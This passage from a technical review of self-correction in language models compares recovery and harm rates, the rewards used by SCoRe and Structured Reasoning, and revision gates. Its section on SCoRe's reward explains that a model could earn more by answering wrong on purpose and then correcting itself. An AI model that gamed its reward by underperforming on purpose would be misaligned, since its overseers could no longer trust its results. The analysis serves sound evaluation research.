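The recovery rate covers only answers that were wrong at the start, so it gives a model no credit for reviewing a correct answer and keeping it. The harm rate does count these decisions, but a model can get a perfect score by never revising anything. Some well-known tests and training methods have nevertheless counted only repairs or only harm.

### Tests made only of wrong answers

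Strong models seldom make mistakes on easy questions, so *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) supplies the mistakes. The experimenter writes the start of the model's response, including an error, and the model continues from there. The benchmark has 286 trivial questions (such as 1 + 1, with "The answer is 3" as the start of the response), 1,313 GSM8K problems with faulty reasoning, and 448 harder mathematics problems with wrong solutions that an earlier model produced.

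Tsui also put the same errors in the user's message. On the GSM8K problems, 14 models without reasoning training reached the right answer 88.1% of the time on average when the error was in the user's message, but only 18.3% of the time when it was in their own response. Tsui calls this gap the "self-correction blind spot". Adding "Wait" after the planted error in the model's own response raised average accuracy from 18.3% to 79.6%.

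Every item contains an error, and Tsui's main experiments have no matching set of responses that start correctly. Readers therefore can't tell whether "Wait" helped the models notice errors or made them start again regardless of what they had written. The difference matters a lot for accurate models. Suppose a model gets 950 of 1,000 questions right, and "Wait" raises its recovery rate as much as it did on the planted GSM8K errors. The model would correct about 31 more of its 50 wrong answers, but changing 3.3% of its right answers to wrong ones would cancel the gain.

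The scoring of empty responses has the same problem. Some models often stopped without adding anything, which Tsui counts as a failure to correct, but stopping would be the best response to a correct answer. When every answer in the test is wrong, a model that always starts again scores as well as one that starts again only when it should. The test lacks a simple control, which would be to give the models correct partial responses to the same questions, with and without "Wait", and count how many end up wrong.

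Kumar and colleagues tested Pair-SFT, which trains a model on wrong answers paired with correct ones, in two ways and got opposite results. In the first test, Gemini 1.0 Pro had to repair faulty programs written by another model, PaLM 2. Pair-SFT raised its success rate from 47.3% to 59.8%, almost as high as SCoRe's 60.6%. In the second, the models reviewed their own programs on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. The Pair-SFT model repaired 7 of its 72 faulty programs but broke 10 of its 92 working ones, so its accuracy fell. The SCoRe model gained 12.2 points. The results differ partly because Pair-SFT hadn't taught the model to repair its own mistakes, and partly because the first test included no working programs for it to break.

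### Training a model only to keep or only to repair

Yang and colleagues produced both extremes by training Llama2-7B on questions paired with only right answers (keep-only) or only wrong answers (repair-only). Their MMLU results show how badly a one-sided score can rank such models.

| Training data | Accuracy before and after review | Correct answers kept | Wrong answers repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
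| Questions and answers only | 48.6% to 48.9% | 70.3% | 28.6% |
| Keep-only | 26.4% to 26.4% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| Repair-only | 47.6% to 27.4% | 5.1% | 47.6% |
| Mixture of keep and repair | 51.2% to 55.5% | 85.5% | 24.0% |

The mixture has by far the highest accuracy after review, but it would not come first on a test made only of right answers or only of wrong answers. The keep-only model would come first on the right answers and the repair-only model on the wrong ones, although these two models have the lowest accuracy after review.

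The keep-only model also started at 26.4%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The right answer was always in its training prompt, so it could learn to copy the answer without learning to solve the problem.

Repair-only training did much less damage on GSM8K. The model kept 80.5% of its right answers, compared with 75.2% after ordinary training, and its accuracy rose from 33.1% to 42.2% on review. One likely reason is that replacing an arithmetic answer usually means working the problem out again, which often leads back to the right answer, whereas a model can switch multiple-choice answers without solving anything.

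On BoolQ, Yang and colleagues also varied the share of training examples in which a correct answer is left alone, while keeping the total amount of training data constant. As that share rose, the model spoiled fewer correct answers but also fixed fewer wrong ones. Accuracy after review was highest when the share was about 40%. The best share would probably be different for a model with a different initial accuracy, since a more accurate model has more correct answers to spoil.

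Adding training examples in which a correct answer is left unchanged can also make a model too reluctant to change its answers. Kumar and colleagues tried adding them with two training methods on Gemini 1.5 Flash, using MATH problems. The first, STaR, trains a model on its own successful repairs. The table gives recovery and harm rates calculated from the study's joint rates.

| Training method | Recovery rate | Harm rate | Net change on review |
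|---|---|---|---|
| STaR, repairs only | 12.1% | 35.4% | −14.2 points |
| STaR, with keep examples | 5.6% | 4.1% | +0.4 points |
| Pair-SFT, repairs only | 11.3% | 6.9% | +1.8 points |
| Pair-SFT, with keep examples | 0% | 0% | 0 points |

The keep examples brought STaR's harm rate down from a very high level. Pair-SFT's harm rate was much lower to begin with, and adding keep examples stopped the model from making any change that affected its score. Both results would look like successes if judged only by harm rate.

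### When an answer is worth revising

The break-even condition tells a developer whether to review every answer. A similar rule applies to a single answer. Let q be the probability that the initial answer is right. A review then repairs it with probability (1 − q) × c and spoils it with probability q × h. If spoiling a right answer does k times as much harm as a repair does good, the model should revise only if

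(1 − q) × c > k × q × h

Solving for q gives the highest probability at which revising is still worthwhile:

q < c ÷ (c + k × h)

In Zhang's BoolQ run, Llama-3.1-70B had a recovery rate of 35.0% and a harm rate of 5.4%. If spoiling a correct answer is as bad as fixing a wrong one is good (k = 1), the model should revise answers that are less than 86.5% likely to be right. The threshold drops to 76.3% if spoiling an answer is twice as bad, and to 56.2% if it is five times as bad. The model's initial accuracy was 89.3%, so its average answer wasn't worth revising, but its more doubtful answers may have been.

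To use the rule, a developer needs an estimate of q for each answer, and recovery and harm rates for answers of that kind. Rates for the whole test can be misleading. The model in the earlier example always gets half of the questions right and has an even chance on the rest. Under the rule, its overall rates of 50% recovery and 16.7% harm would mean revising any answer with q below 75%. That includes all the even-chance questions, where the predicted gain is 16.7 points. The real gain is zero, because on those questions the model changes right answers to wrong ones as often as it corrects wrong ones. The overall harm rate is low because it includes the questions the model never gets wrong.

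Zhang adds a price for computation. The utility of a revision policy, compared with keeping every initial answer, is

P(revised and repaired) − λ × P(revised and spoiled) − η × average cost of revising

Here λ is the relative weight on harm, the same as k above, and η is the penalty for computation. Keeping every answer scores zero. A policy that leads only to unnecessary revisions scores below zero, because it incurs the computation penalty with no offsetting gain.

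Suppose a repair adds 1 to the score, each review subtracts 0.01, and the model repairs 30% of its errors and never changes a right answer to a wrong one. If q is the probability that an answer is right, a review is worthwhile only if (1 − q) × 0.3 is more than 0.01, so the model should leave alone any answer at least 96.7% likely to be right. Zhang's experiments use λ = 1 and η = 0, so they don't test any policy under larger penalties for harm or computation.

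The value of keeping an answer depends on what the review would have done to it. Compared with always revising, keeping a right answer saves one correct answer if the review would have spoiled it, and saves only computation if the review would have left it right. Keeping a wrong answer that the review would have repaired loses one correct answer. To count these cases, an experimenter has to run the review on every question during the evaluation, including those the finished system would leave alone.

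### What training rewards pay for

In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, receives a score (the reward) for each, and becomes more likely to produce answers like those that scored well. The simplest reward is 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one. This reward gives the model as much credit for keeping a right answer as for correcting a wrong one.

A model can earn full credit for leaving correct answers alone without learning to review its work. When Kumar and colleagues trained a model only for the accuracy of its second attempt, both attempts improved, but the gap between them didn't. The model soon rarely changed its answer. On the training problems, it could earn as much by getting the first answer right and keeping it as by learning to correct mistakes.

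SCoRe therefore adds a bonus to the second attempt's reward, equal to ten times the change in correctness. The total reward is 1 for a right answer that stays right, 11 for a wrong answer that becomes right, −10 for a right answer that becomes wrong, and 0 for a wrong answer that stays wrong.

A repair seems to earn eleven times as much as a keep, but the model never chooses between the two. Once it has given its first answer, that answer is either right or wrong. If it is right, the second attempt can earn 1 or −10. If it is wrong, the second attempt can earn 11 or 0. Being right the second time is worth 11 more than being wrong in both cases. With a mark of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward for the second attempt is

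11 × (second mark) − 10 × (first mark)

The model's second attempt cannot change the last term. The bonus therefore multiplies the accuracy reward by 11 without changing the rule for whether to revise or keep an answer, which still weights both mistakes equally. The larger reward does affect training, because SCoRe also penalises the model for drifting from its original behaviour, and that penalty now carries less weight.

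With the bonus, keeping a right answer earns a total of 2 over both attempts, while repairing a wrong one earns 11. A model trained on that total would do better by making a mistake on purpose and then fixing it. Kumar and colleagues train each attempt only on its own immediate reward, so the bonus for the second attempt should not affect the first.

They did try crediting the first attempt with 80% of the second attempt's reward, and found that the model still stopped changing its answers. But that test used a bonus weight of 1. At that weight, for a given second answer, a correct first answer still earns 0.2 more than a wrong one. At SCoRe's weight of 10, it would earn 7 less, so the test doesn't show what would happen if the full bonus reached the first attempt.

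The accuracy figures show no sign of deliberate mistakes on the first attempt. SCoRe training raised first-attempt accuracy on MATH from 52.6% to 60.0%, with or without the bonus. Second-attempt accuracy was 64.4% with the bonus and 62.6% without it, a difference of nine questions out of 500 that could be due to chance.

Han, Di and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models*, designed a reward that penalizes revision. They had found that more than 90% of revisions in four models' reasoning didn't change whether the answer was right. In their format, the model answers, judges its own answer and stops if it approves. Otherwise it has to write a revised solution. The revision reward is 0 for not revising, −0.1 for correcting a wrong answer, −0.3 for revising a wrong answer that stays wrong, and −0.5 for revising a right answer, whether or not it stays right. These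 values don't quite match the description of the method, in which corrections earn a reward and making a right answer wrong brings a heavier penalty than revising it needlessly. The −0.1 may be a misprint for 0.1.

The model also gets a reward of 1 for a correct final answer. The table shows the total rewards, excluding the reward for following the format. SCoRe always requires a second attempt, so its first two rows are empty.

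| Outcome | Final-answer accuracy | SCoRe, second attempt | Structured Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, not revised | 1 | – | 1 |
| Wrong, not revised | 0 | – | 0 |
| Right, still right after revision | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Wrong, repaired | 1 | 11 | 0.9 |
| Right, spoiled | 0 | −10 | −0.5 |
| Wrong, still wrong after revision | 0 | 0 | −0.3 |

Under the Structured Reasoning reward, revising pays only if

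(1 − q) × (1.2c − 0.3) > q × (0.5 + h)

The left side is negative when the recovery rate is below 25%, so a model below that rate should never revise, even when it is certain that its answer is wrong. The next table gives the highest q at which revising is worthwhile for a model with a harm rate of 5%, including the case where the reward for a repair should have been 0.1.

| Recovery rate | Accuracy reward or SCoRe | Structured Reasoning | Structured Reasoning, repair = +0.1 |
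|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80.0% | Never | Never |
| 30% | 85.7% | 9.8% | 17.9% |
| 50% | 90.9% | 35.3% | 42.1% |
| 100% | 95.2% | 62.1% | 66.7% |

If an answer has an even chance of being right and the model repairs half of its errors, revising would raise the chance of a right final answer by 22.5 percentage points but lower the expected reward. Such a strong preference for stopping makes sense if saving computation is a priority, but it discourages many revisions that would improve accuracy. The reward is also higher for giving up on a hard problem (0) than for trying and failing to fix the answer (−0.3).

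Han and colleagues still report accuracy gains. Qwen2.5-7B's average across eight benchmarks rose from 43.6% to 48.0%, compared with 46.6% after standard reinforcement learning. Doubling the weight of the revision reward lowered a smaller model's average on the mathematics tests from 31.0% to 29.9%. Han and colleagues didn't try removing the revision reward, so its contribution to the gains is unclear.

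### Flip rates before and after training

SCoRe improved both rates on MATH with Gemini 1.5 Flash, as the earlier flip counts show. It also improved both on HumanEval with Gemini 1.0 Pro.

| Test | Recovery rate, before and after | Harm rate, before and after | Net change on review, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (500 problems) | 9.7% to 14.5% | 30.0% to 2.3% | −11.2 to +4.4 points |
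| HumanEval (164 problems) | 17.1% to 32.1% | 9.1% to 5.8% | +3.0 to +12.2 points |

SCoRe improved the net result of review on MATH by 78 questions. Of these, 72 came from leaving correct answers alone, because the model spoiled 7 instead of 79. On HumanEval, the net result improved by 15 programs, 12 of them through extra repairs. Counting only repairs would have left out nearly all of SCoRe's effect on MATH.

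A developer could also have avoided the 79 spoiled answers by not asking for a review, so the untrained model's loss on review is an easy baseline to beat. Training for a single attempt is a better comparison. It reached 61.8% on MATH, while SCoRe's second attempt reached 64.4% but took two responses per question. Kumar and colleagues also compared methods that used 32 solutions per problem. A majority vote over 32 fresh solutions raised accuracy by 7.4 points, and a vote in which half of the 32 were revisions raised it by 10.5. That is better evidence that the revisions were worth the computation.

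Ma and colleagues' S²R method first trains a model to imitate examples of checking and correcting, then applies reinforcement learning. They tried one reward that gives 1 or −1 for the final answer, and another that gives 1 or −1 for each attempt and for each verdict the model reaches on its own work. Under the second, approving a right answer earns a separate point. With either reward, Qwen2.5-Math-7B corrected a larger share of its wrong first answers than it had after imitation alone, and changed a smaller share of its right first answers to wrong ones.

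Ma and colleagues also compared having a model check an answer by solving the problem again with having it examine the answer from another angle. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved the problem again, it approved 91.2% of right first answers and caught 56.7% of wrong ones. When it examined the answer, it approved 82.8% and caught 68.0%. They chose the second method for training because its verdicts were more balanced, but balance isn't the goal if most answers are right. With 900 right answers and 100 wrong ones, a model that solved the problems again would reopen 79 right answers and 57 wrong ones. A model that examined the answers would reopen 155 right answers and 68 wrong ones, which is 76 more right answers reopened to catch 11 more errors.

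Structured Reasoning had a similar side effect. Its first stage of training rewards correct verdicts, and it raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B's verdicts on mathematics problems from 56.3% to 87.1%. But the model approved fewer of its right answers, 75.6% instead of 93.0%, averaged across the tests. This share hardly changed on the 500 MATH problems, so the fall came from harder competition problems. Since the format demands a new solution after every rejection, the model would have redone about a quarter of its right answers on the average test. The second stage penalises revising right answers, but Han and colleagues don't give recovery or harm rates after it, so it is unclear whether the penalty solved the problem.

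Abbasloo and Cheng (2026), in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, retrained two open-weight models with SCoRe and tested whether they would keep a right answer when given a counter-argument. Qwen3-8B abandoned a right answer on 10.3% of all questions before training and 12.2% after. The increase is smaller than the spread between repeated runs of the untrained model, so it may be chance, but SCoRe didn't produce the large fall that Kumar and colleagues found on MATH. A counter-argument puts pressure on the model that a plain review doesn't, so this isn't a failed replication. The results do suggest that a model trained to keep its answers under one kind of prompt can still abandon them under another.

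Abbasloo and Cheng's training method rewards the final answer and penalises giving up a right answer as much as refusing a valid correction. After this training, Qwen3-8B gave up a right answer on only 1.0% of questions. In a wider test with 17 sources of counter-arguments, it kept a right answer against a wrong challenger 88.9% of the time, up from 53.3%. But when the challenger was right and the model wrong, it ended with the right answer only 53.3% of the time, down from 84.1%. Overall accuracy on these questions still improved, but the 1.0% figure doesn't reflect the drop in corrected answers.

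### Letting a gate decide

A developer can add a gate instead of retraining the model. A gate is a separate program that decides whether each answer goes for review. Zhang trained gates on questions with known answers. The gates used information available after the first response, such as the model's confidence and whether its answer was in the expected format. A gate decides before the review, so it saves the computation of reviewing every answer it keeps, unlike a program that chooses between the original and revised answers.

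A gate has to be compared with both fixed policies, always keeping the answer and always revising it. The last column shows how far each gate scored above or below the better of the two.

| Model and test | Always keep | Always revise | Gate | Gate against better fixed policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, BoolQ | 80.8% | 72.3% | 86.0% | +5.2 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 43.0% | 43.6% | +0.6 points |
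| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, Corr2Cause | 66.6% | 77.8% | 71.3% | −6.5 points |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, Corr2Cause | 56.1% | 83.7% | 56.1% | −27.6 points |

Qwen2.5-7B's gate is the best case. Reviewing every BoolQ answer lowered the model's accuracy, but the gate picked out enough of the useful revisions to raise it by 5.2 points. Llama's gate looks even better next to the initial answers, with a gain of 26 points, but almost all of that came from the review itself. The DeepSeek model's gate also improved on the initial answers while doing worse than no gate at all. Qwen3-Coder's gate gained nothing where reviewing everything would have gained 27.6 points. (Some of the available gain on Corr2Cause may have come from answering "no" more often, but the gate missed it either way.)

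Zhang also had a program choose one of the three policies for each combination of model and test. It chose the gate in 24 of 28 cases on BoolQ, 11 of 28 on GSM8K and 15 of 26 on Corr2Cause. In 10 of the 82 cases, the chosen policy was less accurate than keeping every initial answer. For example, the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B on BoolQ fell from 85.4% to 83.6% because the program chose to revise everything.

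Zhang calls all the gate results exploratory. The surviving records don't link every result to the settings that produced it, so we can't use them to confirm that each gate was tested only on questions that weren't used to build it. If some questions were used for both, the gates would look better than they are. That makes the 5.2-point gain on BoolQ less certain, but it can't explain why other gates did so badly. Zhang also warns against drawing conclusions from differences of a few tenths of a point, which would include Llama's 0.6.

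### Figures to report together

A report on self-correction needs several figures because no single one properly credits a model for both keeping correct answers and fixing wrong ones. The table gives these figures for GPT-3.5's review of its answers to 1,221 CommonSenseQA questions, using the neutral prompt, in the 2024 study by Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues.

| Figure | Value | Why readers need it |
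|---|---|---|
| Four outcome counts | 916 correct kept, 11 spoiled, 12 repaired, 282 still wrong | They can recalculate every rate and see how few cases lie behind it |
| Recovery rate (c) | 4.1% | A model that never revises scores zero |
| Harm rate (h) | 1.2% | A model that changes every answer scores close to 100% |
| Revision rate | 3.3% | A low harm rate may only mean that the model rarely changes anything |
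| Initial accuracy, which is also the result of always keeping | 75.9% | Review has to beat this to be worthwhile |
| Accuracy when the model always revises | 76.0% | A gate has to beat this as well |

Calculating the revision rate also requires the number of wrong answers that changed to a different wrong answer, which was 17 here. If a system reviews only some of its answers, the report should also give the system's own accuracy on the same questions and the share of answers it sent for review. Otherwise, readers can't tell how many of the unchanged answers were reviewed and kept and how many were never reviewed.
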